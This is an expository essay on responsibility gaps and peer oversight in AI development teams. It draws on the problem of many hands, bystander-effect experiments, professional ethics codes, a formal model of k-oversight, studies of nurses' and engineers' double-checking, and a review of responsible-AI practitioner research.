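# Shared responsibility and peer oversight in AI development teams

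## Why responsibility gets lost in teams, and the case for watching one another

Peer oversight means that members of a team check one another's work and conduct, with some power to object, report or stop the work. In AI development, it ranges from routine checks, such as one engineer reading another's code before it goes live, to drastic steps, such as an employee halting a training run. It draws interest because many people, often at several companies, contribute to a large AI system, and when the system harms someone, nobody may be clearly responsible.

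In a hypothetical case, a company builds a chatbot that tells patients whether to seek urgent care. The data staff start with transcripts from a nurses' telephone line and drop every call shorter than a minute, because most of those are wrong numbers. They note the filter in their documentation. The training staff use the remaining transcripts to train a model to give the advice the nurses gave. The testing staff test it on transcripts held back from the same set, find that it agrees with the nurses in 96 per cent of cases, above the 95 per cent target, and pass it. The launch staff see the pass, add a notice that the chatbot does not replace a doctor, and release it. But some of the calls under a minute came from people with crushing chest pain, whom the nurses had told to hang up and ring for an ambulance. The training data included almost no such calls, and the test data included none.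 When a man with chest pain asks the chatbot what to do, it advises him to rest and see his doctor in the morning, and he dies.

### The problem of many hands

Each group in the example worked to a standard that most people in its trade would accept, so each would have some grounds to feel unfairly singled out. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about governments in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. He thought that the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, distort what responsibility means. He preferred to hold officials personally responsible using two tests, one about causes and one about choice.

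*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) holds that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and if they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Ignorance excuses them only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. All four groups at the chatbot company probably meet the causal condition, since a change in what any of them did might have saved the man. But ignorance may excuse them. None of them knew that the filter had removed emergencies, and taking the groups one at a time, it is hard to call any of them negligent for not knowing. If that holds for everyone, there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

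Thompson thinks people reach that verdict too quickly. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because everyone in the organisation could use it, leaving nobody responsible for anything. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. A smaller failure, such as "nobody looked at what the filter removed", is easier to trace to someone than "the man's death", which no one person caused. He concedes, though, that the harm can still be far larger than all the individual faults combined.

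The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility gap, which they call a void, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. The chatbot case looks more like fragmentation. The data staff can be held responsible for the filter, and the testers for using a test drawn from filtered calls, but the death resulted from the combination, which nobody was in charge of.

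Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits her argument and extends it to machine learning. She had found many hands at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions. Separate groups write separate modules and borrow others from outside. Finished systems depend on other systems, which may be unreliable, and hardware adds faults that are hard to tell apart from faults in the code. Machine learning makes all of this worse, according to Cooper and colleagues, because developers now reuse trained models as well as code, and a borrowed model is itself the work of many hands. Nissenbaum also listed three other barriers to accountability: treating "bugs" as inevitable, blaming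 the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. The first barrier has grown too. A company can attribute the chatbot's fatal advice to the 4 per cent of disagreements that everyone expected, and many experts would regard such errors as normal in a statistical system.

The discussion so far has been about backward-looking responsibility, which means being answerable or blameworthy for something that has gone wrong. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see to it that something goes well. Thompson's remedy relies on the connection between the two. He would have organisations name particular people as overseers, whose job is to watch for structural faults and to fix them or recommend fixes. If the overseers neglect that job, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster. If the chatbot company had told one engineer to check what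 each data filter removed, that engineer would have been answerable for the missed emergencies.

Another response is to hold the whole team or company to account. Collective responsibility belongs to a group as a group, and may or may not pass to each member. The Alan Turing Institute's *Collective and Distributed Responsibility*, a teaching text on data science and AI projects, presents the case that responsibility for a system's behaviour seems to fit best with the team or organisation, because these projects need many kinds of expertise and rely on reused datasets and outside models. It also quotes the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who found the idea "barbarous", and raises the worry that blaming the group weakens each member's obligations.

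Philosophers also disagree about whether a group can be responsible when none of its members is. Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that it can; Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are too quick. This disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems. Thompson points out that a fine on an organisation hurts the people in it anyway, and that individual officials will have to carry out any reform. According to the Turing Institute's text, if a whole group suffers for one member's misconduct, its members also have a reason to watch one another.

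### The argument for a duty

A reason to watch one's colleagues is weaker than a duty to do so. The argument for a duty runs roughly as follows.

1. No one sees the whole of a large AI system, so no single person can catch every serious defect in it.
2. The people who work closest to a defect usually see it before anyone else does.
3. Anyone who can cheaply prevent serious harm should do so.
4. Therefore members of an AI team have a duty to check one another's work, and to object, report or stop when they see serious danger.

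Almost no one who works on an AI system sees the whole of it. Cooper and colleagues describe a process in which some people frame the problem and choose the data, others pick a type of model and train it many times, others select the version that scores best, and others monitor it after release. Even so, they consider tracing a harm through these stages a technical challenge that people can meet. A company could also presumably pay someone to read everything.

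If no one sees the whole system, a team member's peers don't see it either. In *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, the statistician Alex Reinhart pairs the problem of many hands with one of many causes, in which large projects do harm through a combination of factors nobody anticipated. Peers can't protect against a combination that none of them can see, but their knowledge overlaps. The chatbot's defect lay at the handover between data and testing, so a tester who had read the note about the filter would have known both halves of the problem. Four testers reviewing one another's tests would have found nothing wrong. The premise that no one sees the whole system therefore supports checking across groups much more than checking within them.

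Colleagues are the first to see some defects, but not all. Thompson observes that knowledge of an organisation's faulty patterns comes largely from experience inside it, which favours insiders over auditors. But insiders also share assumptions. A nurse from the telephone line, who was not on the team, would probably have spotted the trouble with short calls quickly.

Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee that someone will act on it. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley proposed that a bystander goes through a series of steps before helping. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists the early steps as noticing the event, interpreting it as an emergency, and deciding that one is responsible for acting. Someone who encounters an AI defect can fail at any of these. The defect may look like a line in a spreadsheet, and on the day of release it hasn't hurt anyone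 yet.

The premise that someone who can prevent harm with little sacrifice should do so is hard to dispute as a moral principle, because it is the ordinary duty of rescue. In practice, though, a person may be unable to prevent the harm, or the sacrifice may be large. A tester who spots the missing calls can prevent the harm only if she has stop authority, the right to halt work without first getting a superior's approval, or if escalation works, meaning that she passes the concern to someone with more authority who then acts. Speaking up may also delay the product, annoy the team and, where there is retaliation, get her punished at work. False alarms burden other people too. Where the sacrifice is large, this premise no longer yields a strict duty, and establishing one requires a different argument, perhaps from the size of the possible harm.

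Even if all three premises are granted, they show only that people should act on dangers they happen to see, while the conclusion is that people should look for them. That conclusion holds only if looking also takes little effort compared with the harm it might avert. Reading a one-page note on a data filter before building a test on the data clearly meets this condition, but auditing every colleague's code does not. The argument therefore supports a fairly modest duty to look at the work one's own work depends on and to raise what one finds there. How far the duty goes beyond that depends largely on the employer, who decides how much time, access and protection the staff have.

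### Distrust, and the employer's share

Some people will dislike even the modest duty because they think colleagues who monitor one another stop trusting one another. This would also be a practical problem, because overseers need inside knowledge, and Thompson thinks they are more likely to get it through friendships with colleagues built up over years. If people expect whatever they admit to go into a report, they will admit less, and overseers will know less than they did before oversight became a duty.

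Whether peer oversight damages trust depends a lot on what gets checked and how regularly. Under second-person review, a change takes effect only after someone other than its author approves it. When the rule covers every change by everyone, a review doesn't imply suspicion, and most programmers regard it as part of the job. This defence is weaker when people check each other's conduct rather than their work. In its code of ethics, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the professional society of AI researchers, has tried to soften the problem by asking members who recognise a breach to raise it with the person concerned when that is reasonable. That seems a sensible first step for carelessness but a poor one for deliberate concealment, since it warns the person doing the concealing. In cases of concealment, some loss of trust is probably worth accepting.

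Another complaint is that peer oversight moves the employer's duty onto the staff. A company that has cut its testing budget can tell its engineers that safety is everybody's job, and after an accident it can ask why none of them spoke up.

In principle, a duty on staff does not reduce the duty on managers, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. AAAI asks the same things of everyone and adds that leaders "bear a heightened responsibility". It says leaders should have policies that fit its code and should reward people for following them, and that building a process that tends to enable violations is itself wrong. Thompson is harder still on executives, arguing that they are responsible even for a mistake they did not foresee, so long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are wherever people have strong incentives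 to finish fast.

Still, the complaint is about a real abuse. Staff have this duty only where speaking up carries little personal risk and someone will listen, and only the employer can provide these conditions. A company that calls for peer oversight but provides neither is asking for something its employees do not owe.

### A duty held by everyone

The best-supported objection to shared responsibility is that no one performs a duty that everyone shares. Psychologists call the mechanism diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person tends to act less when others who could act are present.

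In the classic test, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané put New York University students alone in separate rooms for what they described as a discussion of personal problems over an intercom. All the other voices were recordings. Only one microphone was on at a time, so the student heard the others in turn and could not find out what they were doing. One of the recorded speakers mentioned being prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, choked and called for help, and was cut off after 125 seconds. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report it, and stopped waiting after six minutes.

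| Others the student thought were listening | Number of students | Reported before the line cut off | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In Darley and Latané's experiment, every student who believed that nobody else could hear the seizure eventually reported it, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed that four others could hear. The students who didn't report it were still concerned. Many had trembling hands, and when the experimenter came in they asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still deciding whether to help. They suggested that when others are present, the pressure to act and the blame for not acting are both shared, and each person can suppose that somebody else has already acted.

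The groups were small, with 85 and 31 per cent representing eleven and four students out of thirteen. The figures also describe what one bystander does, while a victim cares whether anyone comes. Darley and Latané give the chance that at least one of $n$ bystanders helps as $1-(1-P)^n$, where $P$ is each bystander's probability of helping. With five bystanders and $P = 0.31$, this comes to about 84 per cent by the time the line cut off, almost the same as the 85 per cent for a single bystander. But the victim is likely to wait longer with five bystanders. At 45 seconds, the chance of help was about one half with a single bystander and zero with five.

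That is a milder result than "no one does it", but it is little comfort for an AI team. Delay matters when a release has a date. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which was true of students in closed rooms but is less true in an office, where people can see each other carrying on as normal.

Later research has mostly confirmed the effect and narrowed the conditions for it. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation ($g = -0.35$). The reduction was smaller in dangerous situations, when the risks of stepping in were physical, and when the bystanders knew one another. Danger also mattered in an earlier experiment by Fischer, in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. *The Psychologist*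 reported that when the man was small and thin, 50 per cent of those sitting alone went to help, against 6 per cent of those with company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. In *Would I be helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) noted that half a century of earlier research had measured whether an individual helps, but had almost never examined the chance that at least one person does. They used security-camera footage of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019).

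People can also feel less responsible without doing less. In the survey reported in *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, people in Spain read about an assault that either they or several people had witnessed. Those who read of several witnesses rated the bystander's responsibility slightly lower, at 5.14 against 5.45, but were about as ready to help the victim or call the police. These are stated intentions, and people tend to overstate their willingness to help on questionnaires.

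None of these studies looked at colleagues building software, so applying them to AI teams takes some guesswork. Defects in AI systems are usually ambiguous and slow to do visible harm, and people who raise them risk social or professional harm. The presence of others suppressed helping most under these conditions, but the effect is weaker among people who know one another, as teammates do. Diffusion of responsibility probably still occurs in AI teams, especially since interviews have found that practitioners disagree about who is responsible for an AI system.

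The natural remedy is to give the duty to specific people rather than to everyone. Thompson admits the irony that his solution to the problem of many hands is to create more hands, with more precisely defined jobs. The Turing Institute's text also addresses the worry about diluted responsibility by giving particular people specific duties, such as documenting where data came from or carrying out the risk assessment. Second-person review assigns the duty for each change, because each change has to wait for a reviewer. Theorists have also formalized the idea of a backstop as k-oversight, a property under which at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome.

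However, naming people has a side effect. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* reports that people were less willing to attempt a rescue when they could identify someone more competent nearby. Darley and Latané saw no sign of this when one of the voices on the intercom was a premedical student who said he sometimes worked in emergency wards, but they ran that version with only five participants. If the later finding carries over to companies, appointing a safety expert could make everyone else a little less willing to step in. Naming a reviewer for each handover seems less likely to cause this than putting a single office in charge of all of them.

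### What professional codes already ask

Engineers in the main professional societies have already promised some of this. IEEE's *Code of Ethics* (1990), from the international society of electrical and electronics engineers, committed members to support their colleagues in following the code. The text as revised to June 2020 is stronger (IEEE, 2020). Members agree "to strive to ensure this code is upheld by colleagues and co-workers" and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. Both versions also commit members to seek, accept and offer honest criticism of technical work.

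The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) put a duty to report dangerous systems into its code of ethics in 1992. Under the current code (ACM, 2018), members have an "obligation to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and whistleblowing may be necessary if those in charge do nothing. Members should first assess the situation carefully, because "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". Under a separate clause, they "should also provide constructive, critical reviews of others' work". This goes further than the duty to report, which begins only once someone has noticed a risk, because reviewers have to look for problems. The argument that people should prevent harm when it is easy to do so could not fully justify this duty to look. AAAI adopted both clauses almost word for word in 2019, replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional",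 so its agreement with ACM is not independent support.

The codes are weakly enforced. ACM takes complaints about its members, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation, and AAAI can suspend or expel a member, but neither can penalise the company that employs the person. The codes let a member criticise, report and, in AAAI's case, follow their own ethical judgement about whether to accept an assignment. None of them gives anyone stop authority, which is still up to the employer to grant.

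## A formal model of who could have prevented a harm

An organisation can divide control over a product's decisions among several people in many ways. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) ask which divisions guarantee that, whatever harm results, at least $k$ of those people could have prevented it. They had teams of AI agents in mind, but their definitions apply equally to people.

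### The definitions

A decision mechanism is a map of everything that could happen while a group reaches a decision. Formally, it is a tuple $(V, E, Q, H, A, \{C_a\})$. $V$ is a finite set of situations, and $E$ is the set of possible moves between them. The process starts in a situation in $Q$ and ends when no further move is possible. $H$ is the set of harmful endings. $A$ is the set of agents, and $C_a$ contains the situations in which agent $a$ picks the next move. At most one agent controls any situation, so the agents take turns, and each knows what has happened so far.

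A strategy for agent $a$ is a rule $s$ that specifies a move for every situation in $C_a$. The strategy $s$ avoids harm from a situation $u$ if every path from $u$ to a harmful ending contains a step where $a$ was in control and departed from $s$. So if $a$ had followed $s$ from $u$ onwards, the harm could not have happened, whatever anyone else did.

An agent is counterfactually responsible for a harm if, at some point leading up to it, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided it. The idea comes from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in a 1969 paper and gave cases where it seems to fail. Mohsen and Naumov's version is strict because the agent must have been able to guarantee safety alone, and being able to make harm less likely isn't enough.

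A path to harm belongs to the responsibility gap if no agent meets that bar along it. A mechanism ensures $k$-oversight if at least $k$ different agents are responsible along every path from a starting situation to a harmful ending, so one-oversight means there is no gap.

### Three factories and six factories

Mohsen and Naumov's first example has three lakes, A, B and C, and three factories. Each factory has to dump a load of pollutant into one of two lakes: F1 into A or B, F2 into B or C, and F3 into A or C. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish, and any dead fish count as harm. If the factories choose at the same time, none of them is ever responsible, because whichever lake a factory picks, the other two can still both dump into another lake.

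Taking turns helps a little. Suppose F1 chooses first, then F2, then F3, and each knows the earlier choices.

| F1 chooses | F2 chooses | What F3 can do | Responsible if fish die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Save the fish by choosing C | F3 |
| A | C | Nothing | Nobody |
| B | B | Nothing | Nobody |
| B | C | Save the fish by choosing A | F3 |

The two rows marked "Nobody" are the gap. After F1 chose A, F2 could not have guaranteed the fish's survival by choosing B, since F3 might then have chosen A. F2 is therefore not responsible under the model, which may seem odd because its choice of C doomed the fish.

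Merging control can close the gap, depending on who merges. If one company runs F1 and F2, the gap remains, because F3 can still spoil any plan the company makes. If one company runs F2 and F3, it can always ensure that the three loads go to three different lakes, whatever F1 does, so it is responsible for every harm.

The second example has six factories. F4, F5 and F6 act in that order after the first three, and have the same choices of lake as F1, F2 and F3 respectively. Each lake now borders four factories, and its fish die only if all four send their loads there. If one AI agent decides for all six factories, there is one-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov also consider three agents, giving F1 and F4 to the first, F2 and F5 to the second, and F3 and F6 to the third. If the first three loads go to three different lakes, no lake can reach four loads and the fish are safe. Otherwise, one lake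 has two loads. Two of the remaining factories border that lake, and they belong to different agents, either of which can save the fish by sending its load elsewhere. So two agents are responsible for every harm.

Two agents would also have been enough. If one controls F1 to F3 and the other F4 to F6, each can spread its own three loads evenly, which keeps every lake at three loads or fewer.

### Why k agents are enough

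Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control ensures $k$-oversight, another division of the same decisions ensures it with only $k$ agents. If harm is possible, fewer than $k$ agents can't ensure $k$-oversight, because it requires $k$ different agents to be responsible.

The proof gives each situation a rank $\varphi$. Harmful endings have rank 0 and harmless endings have rank infinity. No move may lower the rank by more than one, so $\varphi(u) \le \varphi(v) + 1$ for every move from $u$ to $v$. Wherever a choice remains, at least one move must keep the rank the same or raise it.

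One ranking that obeys these rules is the smallest number of agents responsible along any path from a situation to harm. If a mechanism ensures k-oversight, that number is at least $k$ at the start. We can now replace the old agents with $k$ new ones, numbered 1 to $k$, where agent $a$ controls every situation of rank $a$. A path to harm starts at rank $k$ or higher, ends at rank 0 and can't skip a rank going down. So for each agent $a$, the path must at some point step from rank $a$ to rank $a-1$. Agent $a$ controlled that step and could have chosen a move that did not lower the rank. Each of the $k$ agents therefore had, from the beginning, a way to prevent the harm.

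A simple algorithm finds out how much oversight a set of decisions allows. It works backwards from the harm:

1. Collect the harmful endings and every situation from which harm is already certain.
2. Add every situation that is one move away from the collection, and then any situation whose moves all lead into it.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing new comes in.

A situation's rank is the number of times the second step has to run before the situation joins the collection. Mohsen and Naumov show that no other ranking gives a higher number, so k-oversight is possible exactly when every starting situation has rank $k$ or more. In the three-factory example, the starting situation joins the first time the second step runs, so its rank is 1. This means no division of control can make two agents responsible for every harm in that example.

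With the six factories, the start has rank 3, so they allow more oversight than the published example has. For instance, one agent can control F1, F2 and F3, while three others control F4, F5 and F6, one each. The agent with three factories could have spread its loads evenly, and both agents at the endangered lake could have held back, so three agents are responsible for any harm. That division uses four agents, but by the theorem three must be enough. For example, one agent can control F2 and F3, another F4 and F5, and the third F1 and F6. The agent with F2 and F3 can always complete an even spread after F1's choice. The agent with F4 and F5 always has a factory on the endangered lake. The agent with F1 and F6 can start by choosing A, after which only A or C can be in danger, and then keep F6's load out of the endangered one.

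The theorem is harder to use in a company, because control over a decision usually goes to whoever has the skill to make it. A company can't hand the data staff's choices to a lawyer just on the basis of a ranking. The theorem is more useful for checking an existing process, since it can reveal harms that nobody, or only one person, could have stopped.

The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the map, but the map grows quickly as decisions are added. Six yes-or-no decisions have 64 possible endings, and thirty have more than a billion. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) studied processes described by a compact logical formula instead of a full map. They proved that checking such a process for gaps is $\Pi_3$-complete, which means that no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. That hardly matters for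 a release process with five signatures, but it might for a large group of AI agents making thousands of choices.

### Other meanings of responsible

Someone who blames F2 for dooming the fish is using a different notion, which Mohsen and Naumov call responsibility for seeing to harm. It falls on the agent whose action removed the last chance of avoiding harm. When agents take turns, at most one of them can do that, so this notion alone can never produce two-oversight.

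Mohsen and Naumov also consider "bimodal" responsibility, which an agent bears if either test is met. With three separate factories, this closes the gap, because F2 is now responsible for the harms that nobody was responsible for before. But the most oversight that any division of control can guarantee is the same under the bimodal notion as under the counterfactual one.

Neither test works well for a committee. In another of their examples, three agents vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all three vote to kill it. No single vote could have saved the cat, and no single vote guaranteed its death, so nobody is responsible on either test. Most people would blame all three. Under best-effort responsibility, all three are responsible, because each failed to take the action most likely to save the cat. However, this definition makes sense only when everyone acts once and at the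 same time, so Mohsen and Naumov leave it out of their model.

Another option is second-order responsibility, which applies when nobody is counterfactually responsible for a harm but an agent could have ensured that somebody would be. F2 also fits this description. If it had chosen B after F1 chose A, F3 would have been able to save the fish, and responsible if it did not. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), repeating this step always closes the gap by order $d$ in a process with $d$ agents. It is unclear whether a company would accept a standard that faults people for not making someone else responsible.

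### Vetoes, advice and votes

The following example is invented, not taken from Mohsen and Naumov. An evaluator tests a new AI model, a reviewer examines the results, and then an executive decides whether to release the model. The company could give them different powers.

| Rule for release | Responsible if the release does harm | Responsible if blocking it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three can veto | All three | The executive, if the other two had approved; otherwise nobody |
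| Evaluator and reviewer advise, executive decides | The executive | The executive |
| Two votes out of three, cast in turn | Nobody, if the evaluator and reviewer both voted for it | Nobody, if the evaluator and reviewer both voted against it |

If the evaluator, reviewer and executive can each veto a release, any of the three could have stopped a harmful one, which gives three-oversight. If the evaluator and reviewer can only advise, or the executive can overrule their vetoes, the executive can release the model whatever they recommend. In this model, the executive alone is then responsible, and the three roles provide only one person's worth of oversight.

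Voting can do worse than advice, because a unanimous board can release a harmful model with nobody responsible. When the evaluator and the reviewer have both voted for release, the executive's vote comes too late to change the outcome. The evaluator could not have guaranteed a block, because the other two might have outvoted her, and the same is true of the reviewer.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) describes the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president must order the launch and two officers must turn their keys together, so each of the three has a veto. If they launch the missiles, all three are responsible. But if the country is under attack and the president doesn't order a response, nobody is responsible for the lack of one, because the president could not have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys.

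The same gap appears when several people at an AI company can each veto a release. Suppose the evaluator vetoes a corrected version of the chatbot that told a man with chest pain to wait until morning, the old version stays in use, and someone else dies. Nobody is counterfactually responsible. The evaluator could not have guaranteed the release, since the reviewer or the executive might have blocked it. Jiang and Naumov point out that clemency for prisoners on death row works this way in many American states. The clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare the prisoner, so when the board refuses, neither could have guaranteed that he would be spared. Changing the order in which they act doesn't close the gap.

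Mohsen and Naumov avoid this problem by counting only the endings marked as harmful. If both yes and no can be harmful, fewer decision procedures ensure that someone is responsible. Naumov and Tao proved that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, somebody is responsible for every outcome only under what they call an elected dictatorship, where every path includes a moment when one person can settle the matter either way. A company that wants vetoes on risky releases and also wants someone to answer for delayed fixes probably needs different rules for releases and fixes.

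### Knowledge, effort and fear

Suppose that under the advisory rule the evaluator hides a failed test, and the executive releases the model, relying on a clean report. Under the definition, the executive is responsible and the evaluator is not, because only the executive could have prevented the release for certain. Most people would say the reverse. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry too heavy to stop hit him from behind. The definition makes the uncle responsible for the crash, since he could have driven on, and not the lorry driver.

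Counterfactual responsibility therefore requires much less than blame does. It resembles the causal half of Thompson's test for moral responsibility, without the excuse of ignorance. Naumov and Tao tried to restore part of that excuse. In their example, Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. There is always a choice that would have given him the other straw, but it seems unfair to hold him responsible for not making it. They therefore require that an agent also know which strategy would have worked. Mohsen and Naumov's model has no such condition. It would count the chatbot's testers as responsible if they had the power to fail the system, even though their results gave them no reason to.

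Having more responsible people may not be a good thing. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) treats it as a defect, using "diffusion" to mean that two or more agents are responsible for one outcome. The paper links this to circles of blame and to bystanders who leave the job to others. Psychologists use "diffusion" for people's tendency to act less when others are present, and no theorem can settle whether shared responsibility produces that tendency. Naumov and Tao proved that, when agents take turns, avoiding shared responsibility altogether requires an elected dictatorship, or an outright dictator if there are only two agents. Two-oversight is therefore incompatible with avoiding "diffusion" in their sense wherever harm is possible.

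Suppose three reviewers can each veto a release, and each independently catches a given fault with probability $p$. The chance that at least one of them catches it is $1-(1-p)^3$, as with Darley and Latané's bystanders. If each catches 60 per cent of faults, together they catch 93.6 per cent. If each checks less carefully because the others are checking too, and catches only 20 per cent, together they catch 48.8 per cent, fewer than one attentive reviewer would catch alone. The three match one attentive reviewer when each catches about 26 per cent.

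Fear can have the same effect as laziness. If the reviewers still notice 60 per cent of faults but dare to object to only a third of those, each again stops 20 per cent and the three together stop 48.8 per cent. Lack of knowledge has a similar effect. If half the faults lie in material that none of the reviewers sees, three attentive reviewers catch only 46.8 per cent of the total. Mohsen and Naumov's definition gives three-oversight in all these cases, because each reviewer had a veto and the model leaves out the effort and risk of using it.

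The 20 per cent is an assumption, and experiments suggest that it is often too pessimistic. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets. Others believed that a partner was searching the same images but could not see the partner's marks. They searched just as hard, and pairs of them found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 64 per cent expected from two people working independently. In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks from a supposedly reliable partner and spent less time on each image than the first inspectors did (7.0 seconds against 8.9). Even so, when the marks stopped appearing, pairs found about 67 per cent of the targets, compared with about 36 per cent for people working alone.

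But effort can fall enough to cancel the gain. Cymek also reviews earlier experiments in which people monitored an automated chemical plant. In one, two people together did not check significantly more of the automation's decisions than one person did alone.

The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging than Cymek's. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital, where the rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always complied, but only 36 of those checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse shared information that could sway the second. The required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked a dose without having to (odds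 ratio 0.71). The nurses may have been more attentive when the check was their own idea, though an observational study can't rule out other differences between the doses.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double-checks or do them badly. Recurring reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague, and the belief that a particular dose carried little risk. They also cite earlier work suggesting that junior nurses hesitate to question a senior's preparation. A junior nurse in that position has the formal power to stop a dose but also has a good reason not to use it.

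Software reviewers respond to how a company assigns reviews, even when their formal powers hardly change. Engineers at Meta often send a code change to a whole team for review. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 12,500 authors in which the recommendation system also named one person, picked at random from its top three suggestions. Time in review fell by 11.6 per cent, and reviewers spent as long as before looking at each change. The trial measured speed and not the number of faults caught, so it supports naming a reviewer to reduce delay but doesn't show whether the named reviewer is better at finding faults.

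## What studies of AI practitioners have found

Researchers can rarely observe work inside AI companies the way Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses double-checking medicines, so they mostly ask people about their jobs. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews 161 studies of AI practitioners, all concerning responsible AI (RAI) work, meaning company work on the fairness, safety, transparency and accountability of AI systems. Much of the evidence is about whether staff who notice a problem can get anyone to act on it, though the review has no heading for peer oversight.

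### The evidence and its limits

Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, searched research databases, and followed citations until they found no new papers. They kept peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025 that gathered evidence from people working in industry. Some of the studies used more than one method.

| Method | Studies using it | Average number of participants |
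|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry (observing and questioning people as they work) | 3 | Not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

Interviews are useful for learning what gets in people's way, but they are poor evidence of whether a remedy works. An engineer can report that her manager ignored a warning, but she usually can't tell how much harm the warning would have prevented. To measure that, researchers would have to compare similar teams with and without peer checks and count the defects that reached users. Only two of the studies in the review are controlled experiments, so it provides very little evidence about whether peer checks reduce harm.

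Most of the studies recruited people in the United States or the United Kingdom. The review gives conflicting figures for how many included Americans (130 of the 161 in one passage, 38 per cent in another). Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Most of the research concerns older, predictive kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study. Their search ended before supervising AI agents became an ordinary part of a developer's job. They also reviewed some of their own work, since all nine of them have published studies that met their criteria.

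### From volunteers to job titles

In late 2019, responsible AI work often depended on volunteers. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who did responsible AI work at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Fourteen did it alone, and eleven did it outside their official jobs. One interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go live.

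Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, heard similar accounts from 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies. An engineer would spot something that looked unfair, talk it over with colleagues and work out a fix. This was a kind of peer oversight, but it depended on which colleagues happened to sit near each other or meet in the hallway.

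Deng and colleagues report that much of this has changed. Studies published since 2023 describe people with jobs such as responsible AI engineer, AI ethics specialist and responsible AI policy analyst. More companies routinely test for unfair results, and some have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits. A few include good documentation in staff performance targets.

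Part of the shift may come from whom researchers can now recruit. Once a company has RAI specialists, interviewers will tend to find them, and specialists will describe more organised work than volunteers did. Vaast's study is less open to this problem because she interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important, though this change in attitudes may not have changed what teams do.

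A job title doesn't give someone the power to stop anything. Some companies have boards that review AI systems, but Deng and colleagues report that these are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. In Mohsen and Naumov's model, a board that can only advise doesn't increase the number of people who could have prevented a harm.

### Deadlines and targets

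Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 studies reported complaints that companies put responsible AI work behind other AI development. These studies don't necessarily cover 120 different companies, and many of the interviewees would have benefited from bigger budgets for that work. But the complaint appears in both the earliest studies and those from 2025.

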